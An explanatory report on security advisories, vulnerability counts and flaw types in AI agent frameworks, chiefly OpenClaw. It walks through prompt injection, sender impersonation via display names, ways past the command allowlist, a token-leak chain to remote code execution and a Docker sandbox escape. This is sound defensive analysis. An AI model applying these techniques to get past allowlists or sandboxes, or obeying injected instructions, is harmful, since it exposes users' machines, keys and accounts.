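# Vulnerability reports, severity ratings and state-linked attacks on open-source AI agent frameworks

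## What agent frameworks are and how a flaw in one becomes a public advisory

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools such as a shell, files, a browser or messaging accounts. On its own, a language model such as Claude or GPT only produces text. The framework finds any instructions to use a tool in that text, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then generates the next step. Many frameworks are open source, so anyone can read the code, run it for free and search it for flaws.

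Many people have searched agent frameworks for security flaws. Peter Steinberger, who created the best-known of these projects, OpenClaw, counted 1,142 vulnerability reports in its first months. A vulnerability report is a private claim to a project that its software has a security flaw, and it may be wrong or a duplicate. A security advisory is a notice that describes a flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Attackers have exploited flaws in at least one framework, Langflow. Analysts have also tied some activity around these projects to state-linked groups, meaning hacking groups that named analysts attribute to a government or its agents.

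### From a chat message to a command

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) points out that the model's output helps determine what an agent framework does, whereas ordinary software is controlled by its code alone. When the model emits a request to run a command, the framework runs it. The paper's description of OpenClaw's parts and the project's own documentation make it possible to trace a single instruction through the whole framework.

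Suppose someone with OpenClaw on a laptop sends it a WhatsApp message from a phone, asking it to find yesterday's invoice and report the total. The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that links OpenClaw to one messaging platform. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted senders, works out which conversation the message belongs to and queues it at the gateway.

The gateway is the OpenClaw component that authenticates connections and passes messages between chat channels, the agent and the host machine. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each host runs one gateway, a long-running process that manages all the messaging connections. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A new device needs approval before it can connect, but the gateway can automatically approve a program on the same machine.

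The agent runtime then manages the exchange with the model. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the runtime loads the session and assembles a prompt from OpenClaw's base instructions, the installed skills and context files. It sends this prompt and the earlier conversation to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. The model might answer with a tool call, such as a structured request to search the Downloads folder. The runtime checks that the request has the right format, but this check does not cover whether the command is a good idea.

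Some tools, such as reading a file, run inside the runtime. A shell command can travel back through the gateway to a separate, privileged process on the user's machine. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, this process compares the command with an allowlist, checks whether anyone has approved it and then executes it. If the session uses a sandbox, the command runs inside a Docker container, a partly isolated environment. Otherwise it runs directly in the host's shell, with full access to files and processes. The output returns to the model, which may issue further commands before generating a reply for the phone.

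OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the approval check as a safety interlock that lets a command run only if the policy, the allowlist and, optionally, the user all agree. By default, however, when there is a single trusted user, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends this default as an intentional choice and not a vulnerability in itself.

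### The four projects

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people install and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services. Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project. It was first called Warelay, but by January 2026 it was better known as Clawdbot. That month he renamed it Moltbot because Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had raised trademark concerns. It became OpenClaw a few days later. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a foundation took over stewardship of the project.

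Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, called OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, reported that it gained 60,000 GitHub stars, which are users' public bookmarks, in the four days after its last renaming and had more than 360,000 by late April. It had 372,800 on 19 May, according to Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026). An AI-generated news summary, ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), put the total at roughly 389,000 in early September.

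Stars reflect interest in a project but are a poor measure of its use. Internet scans are a better one, and Kasabji's *The OpenClaw security crisis* collects several from early 2026. The scanning company Censys counted about 1,000 publicly reachable OpenClaw installations on 25 January and over 21,000 on 31 January, and Bitsight found more than 30,000 over a longer period. These scans miss every installation that keeps the default setting, which accepts only local connections, so the true number of users was probably a good deal higher. Many people also take part in OpenClaw's development. Steinberger, quoted by The AI Corner, said that more than 18,000 people had opened an issue or proposed a code change within eight months, and that almost 3,000 had code in the project.

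Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages built around a file of written instructions. OpenClaw loads these instructions into the model's context at the start of a session and treats them as trusted. Most skills come from ClawHub, the project's marketplace, which listed more than 10,700 in February 2026. Skills can therefore be used for supply-chain attacks, which reach users through a package, account or download they already trust. After researchers found malicious skills in February, ClawHub added automatic screening. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills that the screening had not blocked between February and May.

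OpenClaw's 2.0 release changed installation, memory, skills, plugins and security, among other parts, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Studies of the code from the spring therefore describe an older version.

The other three projects serve developers who are building their own applications:

- Langflow is a visual builder. A developer connects boxes on a screen, each standing for a model, a data source or a piece of Python code, and Langflow runs the result on a server that other programs can call.
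- LangChain, released in October 2022, is a library of ready-made parts for linking model calls to documents and tools. Its companion LangGraph handles longer tasks, which a developer lays out as a graph of steps with a saved state.
- Mastra does a similar job for developers who write in TypeScript, a language common in web applications.

Use of these three is harder to measure because libraries are hidden inside the products that other companies build with them, and download counts include repeat downloads by automated systems. Who must act on an advisory also depends on whether the software is an assistant or a library. An OpenClaw user can update the program directly, but someone using a product built on LangChain has to wait for the product's developer, and may not know that the product contains LangChain.

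### Why a compromise is costly

Remote code execution means that an attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. In most software, an attacker needs a serious bug to do this. But OpenClaw runs commands as part of its normal work, and a Langflow server runs Python. An attacker who gets past the login, or who makes the model follow their instructions, may not need another bug.

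These programs also hold keys to other services. Kasabji reported in February 2026 that OpenClaw stored API keys and OAuth tokens as plain text in local folders. An API key lets a program use a paid service, and an OAuth token lets it act in a user's account without the password. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed that an outsider could reach Anthropic API keys, Slack credentials and complete chat histories on installations exposed to the internet. An intruder who breaks into one agent can therefore get into email, workplace chat and cloud storage, where the intruder's activity looks like the user's own. Owners who discover a compromise have to replace every key the agent could reach, because updating the program does not cancel stolen keys.

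It is often easier for an attacker to manipulate the model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. The danger is greatest when an agent can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out, a combination that the developer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". OpenClaw is designed to do all three. Its maintainers accept much of this risk, and advise users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage by controlling who can message the agent and where it can act.

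### From private report to published advisory

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately first. OpenClaw asks researchers to email its security address and keep the flaw private until a fix exists, and offers public credit in return. GitHub provides a private reporting form that maintainers can switch on. Researchers don't have to follow these procedures. They can publish immediately or set a deadline after which they will release the details whether or not the flaw is fixed.

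The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a report is valid, how serious it is and what to fix first. The maintainers make these decisions, and no outside body routinely reviews them. In early 2026 OpenClaw was poorly prepared for this work. Li and colleagues note that the project had no security response team when contributions opened up in January and February, and Suwansathit and colleagues note that it attracted intense attention from researchers before it had a mature process for handling disclosures. By August the people maintaining and securing it included OpenClaw Foundation staff and a Red Hat engineer, according to Cochran.

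What counts as a flaw depends on what the software promises. OpenClaw promises to protect one person, or one team whose members trust each other, on each gateway. Its maintainers therefore close several kinds of report without action, including:

- prompt injection that does not also get around a policy, a login or a sandbox;
- attacks that assume hostile users sharing one gateway;
- missing web protections on a gateway that only its own machine can reach.

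A project that promised to keep its users apart would have to treat the second kind as a serious flaw, so two frameworks can behave the same way and have different numbers of advisories.

If the maintainers accept a report, they write a fix. GitHub lets them prepare it in a private copy of the code, but the change becomes visible once they merge it into the public project. An attacker who reads the change can sometimes work out the flaw before most users have updated. Maintainers can also fix a flaw without ever publishing an advisory, so users have no particular reason to update quickly.

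The maintainers normally draft the advisory on GitHub, which gives it an identifier beginning with GHSA. They choose its wording, its severity and when to publish it, and GitHub's staff do not have to approve it first. The staff review advisories for GitHub's central database, which GitHub uses to automatically warn developers whose projects depend on the affected package. That review can happen after publication.

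### CVE numbers, outside scores and the KEV catalog

An advisory can be published without a CVE record, which is a uniquely numbered entry in the international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. Only organisations allowed to assign these numbers, called CVE numbering authorities, can create a record. They include GitHub and VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. GitHub assigns a number when maintainers ask for one and the request meets the rules. If the maintainers do not ask GitHub, a researcher or VulnCheck itself can start the process.

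GCVE's *CVE-2026-28453* (2026), an entry in a European vulnerability database, shows this delay. OpenClaw unpacked a type of archive file without checking the file paths inside it, so an attacker could use a crafted archive to write files outside the intended folder and possibly run code. Version 2026.2.14 fixed this, and the flaw became public on 16 February 2026. VulnCheck reserved a CVE number on 27 February and published the record on 5 March, 17 days after the disclosure. Any company that tracks flaws only by CVE number would have missed it until then.

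Outside organizations then score the flaw using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10. The numbering authority usually supplies the first score. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the government's standards institute NIST, copies each new record and may add its own score, although it has had a backlog since early 2024. VulnCheck scored the archive flaw 7.5 and the NVD scored it 9.8, both using the same version of CVSS. VulnCheck's score assumed that an attacker could read data but not change anything, which fits poorly with a flaw that lets an attacker write files. Both scores remain in the record, and users have to decide which to follow.

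For many records, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also assesses whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate an attack and how much control they would gain. On 9 March its analysts recorded no exploitation of the archive flaw. GCVE still showed that same assessment in mid-November, so it may not reflect any exploitation since March.

CISA also decides what enters the KEV catalog, its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. A flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. A high CVSS score is neither required nor enough for listing. US civilian federal agencies must deal with a listed flaw by a set date, and many private companies use the list to decide what to fix first. Listing can lag behind the first attacks because someone has to notice an attack and share the evidence. VulnCheck keeps its own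 list of exploited vulnerabilities and gathers some of its evidence from honeypots (deliberately exposed systems that record attacks), which the company calls "canaries".

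## How many vulnerabilities have been reported, and what the counts measure

Counts of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities in 2026 range from 5 to more than 1,300, mostly because people counted different things at different times. Some counted the reports that OpenClaw received, while others counted the advisories it published or the CVE records that followed. All of these totals changed from week to week.

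### OpenClaw's totals

Steinberger gave the best-known figures at a conference in April 2026. OpenClaw had received 1,142 vulnerability reports, an average of 16.6 a day, including 99 labeled "critical". The project had published about 469 and closed 60%, according to AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026), a written summary of the talk. Steinberger called all 1,142 "security advisories", a term GitHub also uses for private reports that nobody has confirmed. Anyone who takes the term to mean published advisories will think there were more than twice as many as there were.

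The figures are consistent with each other. The 469 published advisories are 41% of the 1,142 reports. Together with the 60% that were closed, they account for practically all the reports, so "closed" must mean closed without publication. At 16.6 a day, that many reports take about 69 days to arrive. Counting back 69 days from early April gives the end of January, when the project took its present name and suddenly became famous.

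Steinberger's later post, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, starts the count on 10 January. By 30 April, GitHub showed 1,309 reports. The project had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, and the other 28 were apparently undecided. The published share was still 41%, but new reports had slowed to roughly eight a day, with 167 added in the three weeks or so since the talk.

Published advisories are a better guide to real flaws, because the maintainers have accepted each one. Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, collected 470 from the 75 days between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day. They describe these advisories as "filed" against OpenClaw, but their total almost equals Steinberger's figure for published ones. They divide the advisories into three waves:

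- 73 between 31 January and 16 February, about four a day;
- 150 between 17 and 28 February, more than twelve a day;
- 247 between 1 March and 15 April, about five a day.

The late-February burst began while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the earlier flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues call the initial 73 a coordinated audit, which is doubtful. When the total stood at 73, the security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found 15 of them, more than any other source, so the other 58 must have come from several people or teams.

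*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted every advisory that OpenClaw had published by 15 May. There were 602, which was 132 more than a month earlier, or between four and five new advisories a day. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found 629 OpenClaw advisories in GitHub's central database on 23 September, more than for any other project. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, was second with 421. The September count included only advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed, so the difference between 602 and 629 does not show how many OpenClaw published over the summer.

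CVE records lagged far behind at first and then caught up. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh, 2026) counted 495 CVEs for OpenClaw in the first half of the year. stack.watch's *Openclaw Openclaw* (2026), a tracker that uses NVD data, listed 638, the newest dated 26 September.

| Unit counted | Period in 2026 | Total | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | About 69 days to early April | 1,142 | 16.6 | AI Engineer |
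| Reports received | 10 January to 30 April | 1,309 | 11.8 | OpenClaw |
| Published advisories | 31 January to 15 April | 470 | 6.3 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| Published advisories | 31 January to 15 May | 602 | 5.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Advisories reviewed by GitHub | 31 January to 23 September | 629 | 2.7 | Segal and colleagues |
| CVE records | January to June | 495 | 2.7 | Kroah-Hartman |
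| CVE records | 1 January to 26 September | 638 | 2.4 | stack.watch |

### Why trackers disagree

The counts differed most in the early months, when few of OpenClaw's advisories had CVE numbers. AKAOMA's *openclaw CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) listed 5 CVE records on 15 February. A wave of advisories that ended the next day brought the published total to 73. Li and colleagues, using public trackers, reported more than 100 advisories and more than 10 CVE records by April. By the middle of that month, 470 advisories had been published.

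Trackers can also count CVEs at different stages. *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), updated hourly, had separate columns for CVE numbers assigned, records published, numbers reserved and advisories awaiting a number.

Duplicates inflate some totals. GitHub's central database includes advisories from the projects themselves and entries from the NVD, so the same flaw can appear twice. GitHub withdraws the extra entry but leaves it visible so that old links still work. GitLab's *Advisories for Nuget/Openclaw package* (2026) still listed one of these withdrawn entries. It also filed the entry under NuGet, which is for Microsoft's .NET packages, although OpenClaw is a JavaScript package on npm. The security company Corgea listed entries marked "Duplicate Advisory" alongside the rest. Its total was exactly 100, which looks more like a limit on how many entries its page can load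 than a real count.

The counts also depend on which names they cover. The project has changed its name more than once, and a search for "OpenClaw" may miss records filed under an old name. Other records are for a plugin or for ClawHub. Of the 638 CVE records at stack.watch, 608 were filed under the main program's name. *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, a tracker page that covers only the npm package, had 401.

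The number of notices can also differ from the number of flaws. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050124* (2026) is a single bulletin about 31 OpenClaw vulnerabilities. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the 24 confirmed flaws from an audit by the security company Trail of Bits took up 27 private advisories.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) collected 358 public GitHub issues with a security label and, after checking them, kept the 180 that described a concrete problem. These issues are separate from the 1,142 private reports, though some may concern the same flaws.

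OpenClaw's list of published advisories is the best source for the number of flaws the project has acknowledged, because it does not depend on when someone assigns a CVE number or which product name they choose.

### The comparison with Linux and curl

According to *OpenClaw's Growth Amid AI Security Slop*, an AI-generated summary of Steinberger's talk, he also compared OpenClaw's 16.6 reports a day with figures for two much older projects. He cited 8 or 9 reports a day for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and a total of about 600 for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

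The kernel figure is close to the rate at which the kernel project used to issue CVE records. The heise online article *Linux* put that rate at around 55 a week, or about eight a day. In a post, gregkh counted 3,069 records for flaws fixed in 2024, which is 8.4 a day. If Steinberger was using these numbers, he was comparing unchecked claims about OpenClaw with flaws that the kernel developers had already fixed.

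But the 8 or 9 a day could also refer to private reports to the kernel's security list. The developer Willy Tarreau, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), put these at 5 to 10 a day since the start of the year. If so, the comparison is fair, and OpenClaw was receiving roughly twice as many reports as the kernel. According to Tarreau, most of the kernel reports were now correct, whereas OpenClaw closed more than half of its own as invalid.

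The order is reversed for CVE records. According to Kroah-Hartman, the kernel had 2,308 in the first half of 2026, or nearly 13 a day, while OpenClaw had 495, or fewer than 3 a day. However, the kernel's developers give a CVE number to any potential vulnerability they fix, because they cannot know how each user runs Linux.

The kernel's daily CVE rate also depends on when its team has time to review reports. In July the team published 432 CVE records in two days. According to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*, Kroah-Hartman said the team was clearing a review queue after six weeks of conferences and holidays. Waves of OpenClaw advisories may likewise depend partly on the maintainers' schedules, not just on how quickly people found flaws.

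Curl's 600 is harder to interpret, but it probably counts reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, expected it to publish close to 50 CVE records in 2026, its highest number ever, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). A total of 600 published flaws would therefore be surprising. If the 600 are reports, OpenClaw received almost twice as many in about ten weeks as curl had received in total. About 15 or 16% of curl's recent reports were real vulnerabilities. At that rate, 600 reports would yield fewer than 100, compared with the 469 advisories OpenClaw had already published.

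Steinberger's comparison is therefore a reasonably accurate description of his workload, but it is much less useful for judging whether OpenClaw is more dangerous than Linux or curl.

### Langflow, LangChain and other frameworks

OpenClaw has far more CVE records than any other agent framework. In Kroah-Hartman's ranking of individual products for the first half of 2026, OpenClaw came fourth with 497 records, and Apple's iOS and iPadOS came tenth with 124. No other agent framework was in the top ten, so Langflow, LangChain, LangGraph and Mastra each had at most 124 records under their own names, about a quarter of OpenClaw's total, and possibly far fewer. The ranking could miss some of their records, because 888 records in it had no product name.

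The counts differ partly because the projects include different things. OpenClaw is a complete program with its own logins, permission checks and connections to 15 messaging platforms, and a mistake in any of these produces an OpenClaw advisory. LangChain is a library, and Zhang and colleagues point out that developers who use a library build the surrounding application and decide what it may do. If a developer makes a mistake in the application's login, the flaw is in that application and isn't included in LangChain's count.

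A low count is not evidence of safety. Attackers have exploited Langflow despite its much smaller number of records.

### What drives the volume

Popularity, more searching for flaws, fuller disclosure, rapid code growth and poor code could all raise the number of reported vulnerabilities. The evidence is strongest for more searching and fuller disclosure. The counts are much weaker evidence of whether OpenClaw's code is worse than other projects' code.

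The increase extends well beyond OpenClaw. Segal and colleagues found 10,492 reviewed advisories published on GitHub in 2026 up to 23 September. Each of the previous three years had between 3,376 and 3,693. Without OpenClaw's 629 advisories, the 2026 total would still be more than two and a half times the highest total from those three years.

Long-established software has seen the same rise. Each new version of the Linux kernel used to fix about 500 flaws with CVE numbers and now fixes nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in* reported that in July Microsoft fixed 620 bugs in one monthly update and Google fixed 433 in Chrome. It is more likely that AI tools have made flaws much easier to find than that so much old code suddenly got worse. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project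 in which engineers using such tools found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects in the first week.

The AI companies' own searches account for little of the rise in CVE records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's programme for finding bugs in other people's software. By November the programme had produced 37,966 findings but only 442 CVE records, about 0.5% of those published that year. If AI is causing the increase, most of it must come from the many other people who use similar tools.

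Disclosure policy strongly affects comparisons between projects. According to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*, the Linux kernel went from almost no CVE records of its own to the third-highest number in 2024 and the highest in 2025, after its developers gained the right to assign CVE numbers themselves. Kroah-Hartman praised OpenClaw for documenting all its issues and said that companies such as Apple and Microsoft report only the flaws they consider "high".

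Of the 446 OpenClaw advisories that Zhang and colleagues analysed in detail, 146, or about a third, had a high or critical rating. At that rate, OpenClaw would have roughly 160 CVE records instead of 497 if it had sought CVE numbers only for such flaws, about as many as Android's 153. But disclosure policy cannot explain the 1,142 reports, because people sent them before the maintainers decided what to publish.

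OpenClaw's popularity clearly attracted some of those people. Steinberger called every CVE record against it a "career trophy" for the person who finds the flaw. But popularity alone does not produce hundreds of records. According to Li and colleagues, React, a library for building web interfaces, had more GitHub stars than any other software project until OpenClaw overtook it in March. React does not appear in Kroah-Hartman's top ten either.

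Steinberger attributes the fall in reports during April to the work done to secure the program. But OpenClaw was also gaining fewer than 1,000 stars a day by then, down from about 15,000 at the end of January, so fewer newcomers were looking at it. It is therefore unclear how much its popularity affected the number of reports.

Rapid growth of the code added flaws. According to AI Engineer, OpenClaw accumulated about 30,000 commits (recorded code changes) in its first five months, or around 200 a day. One CVE record listed by stack.watch describes a way to bypass the approval check for commands. The flaw affects only versions 2026.5.1 to 2026.7.0, so it was introduced after Steinberger gave his April figures. Checking the first affected version in every advisory would help measure the effect of growth, but many records give only the version that fixed the flaw.

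Suwansathit and colleagues found that each of OpenClaw's 15 messaging adapters had its own code for checking who had sent a message, and that the same mistake kept recurring. These adapters account for 119 of the 470 advisories. This suggests a real weakness in OpenClaw's design, but it also means that one bad decision can add dozens of advisories to the total.

Attempts to compare the number of flaws with the size of the code have not worked well. A commenter replying to Kroah-Hartman said OpenClaw had 382,000 lines, a tenth of the kernel's size, and a fifth as many CVE records. But the kernel has tens of millions of lines, so 382,000 is far less than a tenth. The OpenClaw figure is also suspect, because Zhang and colleagues counted 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files in its repository in June, which would average only 23 lines each if the total were 382,000. The commenter probably measured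 only part of the code or an older version.

A fairer test would give the same team the same amount of time on several projects and compare the flaws it confirmed. Trail of Bits has come closest to this, but it published its first-week results as a combined total for all 19 projects. Its separate audit of OpenClaw confirmed 24 further flaws, none of them critical, which shows that earlier searches had missed some. OpenClaw had published more than 600 advisories by the time ClawBeat reported the audit's results in September.

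## What kinds of flaw the advisories describe

Most OpenClaw advisories describe familiar programming mistakes, such as a missing permission check or a file path that leads outside its folder. These mistakes matter more in an agent framework because the framework can already run commands and read private files.

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted their 470 advisories by the component in which the unsafe operation happens, counting each advisory once. They also divided an attack into six stages and marked the stages at which an attacker could use each component. Five stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers added the sixth, "context manipulation", for attacks that change what the model reads so that it requests the wrong action.

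### Where the flaws are

The table compares a snapshot of 190 advisories from February with the full set from mid-April.

| Component | What it does | February | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes messages | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Chat-channel input | Receives messages and checks who sent them | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command policy | Decides whether a shell command may run | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
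| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's requests into actions | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container boundary | Confines commands to a Docker sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | Installs and loads third-party extensions | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Model context | Assembles the text that the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Other | Host system, model provider, messages between agents | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |

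Command policy fell from first place to third even though its count rose from 46 to 77. The gateway and chat-channel counts grew much faster, and together they account for 165 of the 280 advisories added between the two dates. Their faster growth may partly reflect where researchers were looking. Once someone had found a mistake in one chat adapter, they could easily check the other 14 for it.

The gateway also has the largest number of serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Together these make up 45% of its advisories, compared with about a third in the set that Zhang and colleagues analysed. Every other component communicates through the gateway, so an attacker who controls it can reach all of them.

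The container boundary has fewer advisories, but 16 of its 39 are rated critical or high. OpenClaw used to pass sandbox settings to Docker without checking them. Someone who could change those settings could give a sandboxed program access to Docker's controls, and the program could then start a new container with access to the whole machine. Until a fix added 691 lines of code and removed 6, the sandbox had depended almost entirely on Docker's default settings.

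### Names that anyone can take

OpenClaw's owner can list the people allowed to give it instructions. On most messaging services, an account has a permanent identifier assigned by the service and a display name or username that the account holder can change. Several of OpenClaw's adapters accepted either one as proof of identity.

The adapter for Nextcloud Talk, an open-source chat service, accepted a message if either the sender's permanent identifier or their display name matched the list of permitted senders. If the owner had permitted the account with the identifier "alice", anyone else on the same chat server could change their display name to "alice" and OpenClaw would obey their messages. They needed no password or special privileges.

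Telegram usernames are also a problem because people can give them up and others can claim them. If an owner had permitted a friend's username, a stranger who later claimed it could get access without any attack.

The developers had deliberately included name matching as a convenience. One of their automated tests checked that OpenClaw accepted messages from a permitted Telegram username, and the fix changed it to check that OpenClaw rejected them. To avoid locking out existing users, the developers also wrote a repair tool that looks up the permanent Telegram number for each listed username. If someone else had already taken over a username, the tool would presumably save the new holder's number.

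In the February snapshot, 13 of the 35 chat-channel advisories described this mistake, in adapters for Google Chat, Discord, Matrix, iMessage and other services. Another ten described adapters that accepted incoming requests without properly checking that they came from the messaging service. One of these ten, for the telephone service Twilio, concerned an option labelled "less secure" in the documentation. The other 12 involved adapters that leaked credentials or passed hostile content to the agent.

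Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 of the naming flaws. The adapters contain the same error even though they deal with different services, which supports this argument. But a mistake in a shared check would affect every channel.

### Commands judged by their text

OpenClaw can restrict the model to a list of approved commands. To enforce the list, it reads the text of each command and works out which program will run. But the shell, the program that actually carries out the command, has its own rules for reading the same text. In late February the developers fixed three flaws that arose because the two readings could differ:

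- **Joined lines.** The shell can join a line to the next one before running it. OpenClaw's parser did not do this, so it could miss a hidden command that appeared only once the pieces were together.
- **Programs that contain other programs.** BusyBox is a single program that contains many small tools, including a shell. If a user permanently approved one shell command run through BusyBox, OpenClaw recorded BusyBox itself as approved. Later commands could then use its shell to run anything.
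- **Shortened options.** Many programs accept an abbreviated form of a long option name. OpenClaw blocked dangerous options only when someone spelled them out in full.

A longer list of forbidden words would not solve this, because the same command can be written in many ways. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend refusing any command that the parser cannot interpret reliably, or running approved programs without a shell. The second option would remove the mismatch, but users would lose shell features such as sending one program's output to another.

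OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes the approval system as "guardrails for operator intent" and recommends sandboxing and separate hosts for stronger protection. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking, so the command-policy flaws matter most to users who have turned the restrictions on.

### How moderate flaws combine

An attacker can sometimes combine several limited flaws to take over a machine. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed one such attack from fixes that OpenClaw's developers made in February:

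1. A tool call could specify which gateway to connect to, and OpenClaw accepted any address. An attacker who could steer the model could make OpenClaw connect to the attacker's own server.
2. OpenClaw sent its access token at the start of the connection, so the attacker's server received a copy.
3. The attacker could use the token to log in to the real gateway as an operator. Operators could send a command that changed the list of approved programs, so the attacker could approve a program of their choice, which OpenClaw would then run on the host.

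The result is remote code execution, which the researchers call "unauthenticated" because the attacker starts without a login. The attack still works only if the model follows the attacker's instructions and the attacker can reach the gateway, which by default accepts only local connections. The paper refers to three separate advisories, but its reference list contains only two, one of which covers two code changes.

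Someone who triages the reports one at a time could reasonably rate each flaw as moderate and miss what the flaws allow together. Accepting any gateway address does not by itself run a command, and an operator who changes the approved list is normally the machine's owner.

Fixing one piece of code may also leave the same flaw elsewhere. OpenClaw accepted unchecked gateway addresses in both its messaging code and its tool-handling code, and the developers had to fix each separately. Similarly, *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that earlier fixes to Langflow's automatic login made the login tokens expire sooner, but that Langflow still gave them to anyone who asked.

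Suwansathit and colleagues trace these problems to a design in which each component makes its own decisions about trust. They propose a central check of who started a request and exactly what it would do on the host. In the February attack, no single check covered the whole route from the model's tool call to the command on the host.

### What the source-code audit found

Zhang and colleagues at the University at Buffalo sorted OpenClaw's flaws by type of mistake and tested whether automatic scanners could find them. Of the 602 advisories published by 15 May, they dropped 130 because they could not identify the code change that fixed the flaw, and another 26 because the fix changed no JavaScript or TypeScript that the scanners could read. The remaining 446 form a benchmark called OpenClawBench, which pairs each advisory with the vulnerable version of the files. In an appendix, they report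 that only 365 advisories had a link to a fix, which is hard to reconcile with the 446.

OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers had already labelled each advisory using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The largest class was authorization bypass, with 77 advisories. Four closely related classes, for missing or faulty access checks, add another 59, which brings the total to about three in ten. The next largest classes were:

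- path traversal, in which a crafted file path leads outside the permitted folder (31);
- command injection, in which a program treats data as part of a command (30);
- server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a program contact an address it should not (20).

The researchers then wrote new rules for two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. They developed the rules on 229 advisories published before 1 April and tested them on the 217 published afterwards. Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later advisories with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new ones. CodeQL's detection rate rose from 13.8% to 75.1%.

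These figures overstate how well the new rules work. The researchers counted an advisory as detected if the scanner raised any alert in a file that the fix had changed, even an alert about something else, so a scanner that raises more alerts will tend to score higher. On the full OpenClaw code from June, CodeQL raised 3,756 alerts with the new rules and 216 with its standard rules, although 21 of the 104 queries in that run did not finish in time. A reviewer checked 25 alerts from each scanner and found that only 3 in each sample matched the weakness the rule was meant to find.

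The standard rules' poor results are more convincing, because the generous scoring applied to them too. The researchers explain that these rules target conventional web applications, whereas an agent framework builds prompts, loads skills and opens addresses that the model supplies.

The scanners' success also depended on the type of flaw. Semgrep's standard rules found none of the 15 flaws involving symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, but the new rules found 13. These mistakes tend to look alike in the code. Both scanners did much worse on incomplete blocklists, finding only 6 and 8 of the 16 even with the new rules. A list with a missing entry looks like any other list, so a scanner would need a separate record of what should be on it. The shortened options that got past OpenClaw's command policy are a similar case.

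### Why so few advisories are about prompt injection

Only 11 of the 470 advisories, or 2.3%, concern the model's context, the component most directly exposed to prompt injection. Yet many security researchers consider prompt injection one of the main dangers of AI agents. Li and colleagues warn that it could make an agent send out private data, install software or change system settings.

One reason is that OpenClaw's maintainers decided not to treat most prompt injection as a vulnerability. The project's security policy from February listed "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope, but its public trust page puts prompt injection first among the risks of AI agents and states that "Nothing is out of scope." The later trust model falls between the two, since it allows reports of prompt injection that also defeats another protection.

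This is partly a dispute about what counts as a security boundary. Li and colleagues argue that prompt injection is an authorization bypass when an agent meets all three conditions of the "lethal trifecta". OpenClaw's trust model lists the claim "Prompt injection alone proves auth bypass" as a common misreading. The maintainers' position makes sense for deciding which code to fix, but users who judge OpenClaw by its advisories will see little sign of a risk the maintainers acknowledge.

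The format of an advisory is another obstacle, because an advisory has to name the affected versions and the fix. If a model is summarizing an email for its user and follows an instruction hidden in the text, there may be no faulty line of code. The outcome depends on the model, which another company usually trains and the user can replace. An accurate advisory would have to list every version of OpenClaw as affected, with no fixed version.

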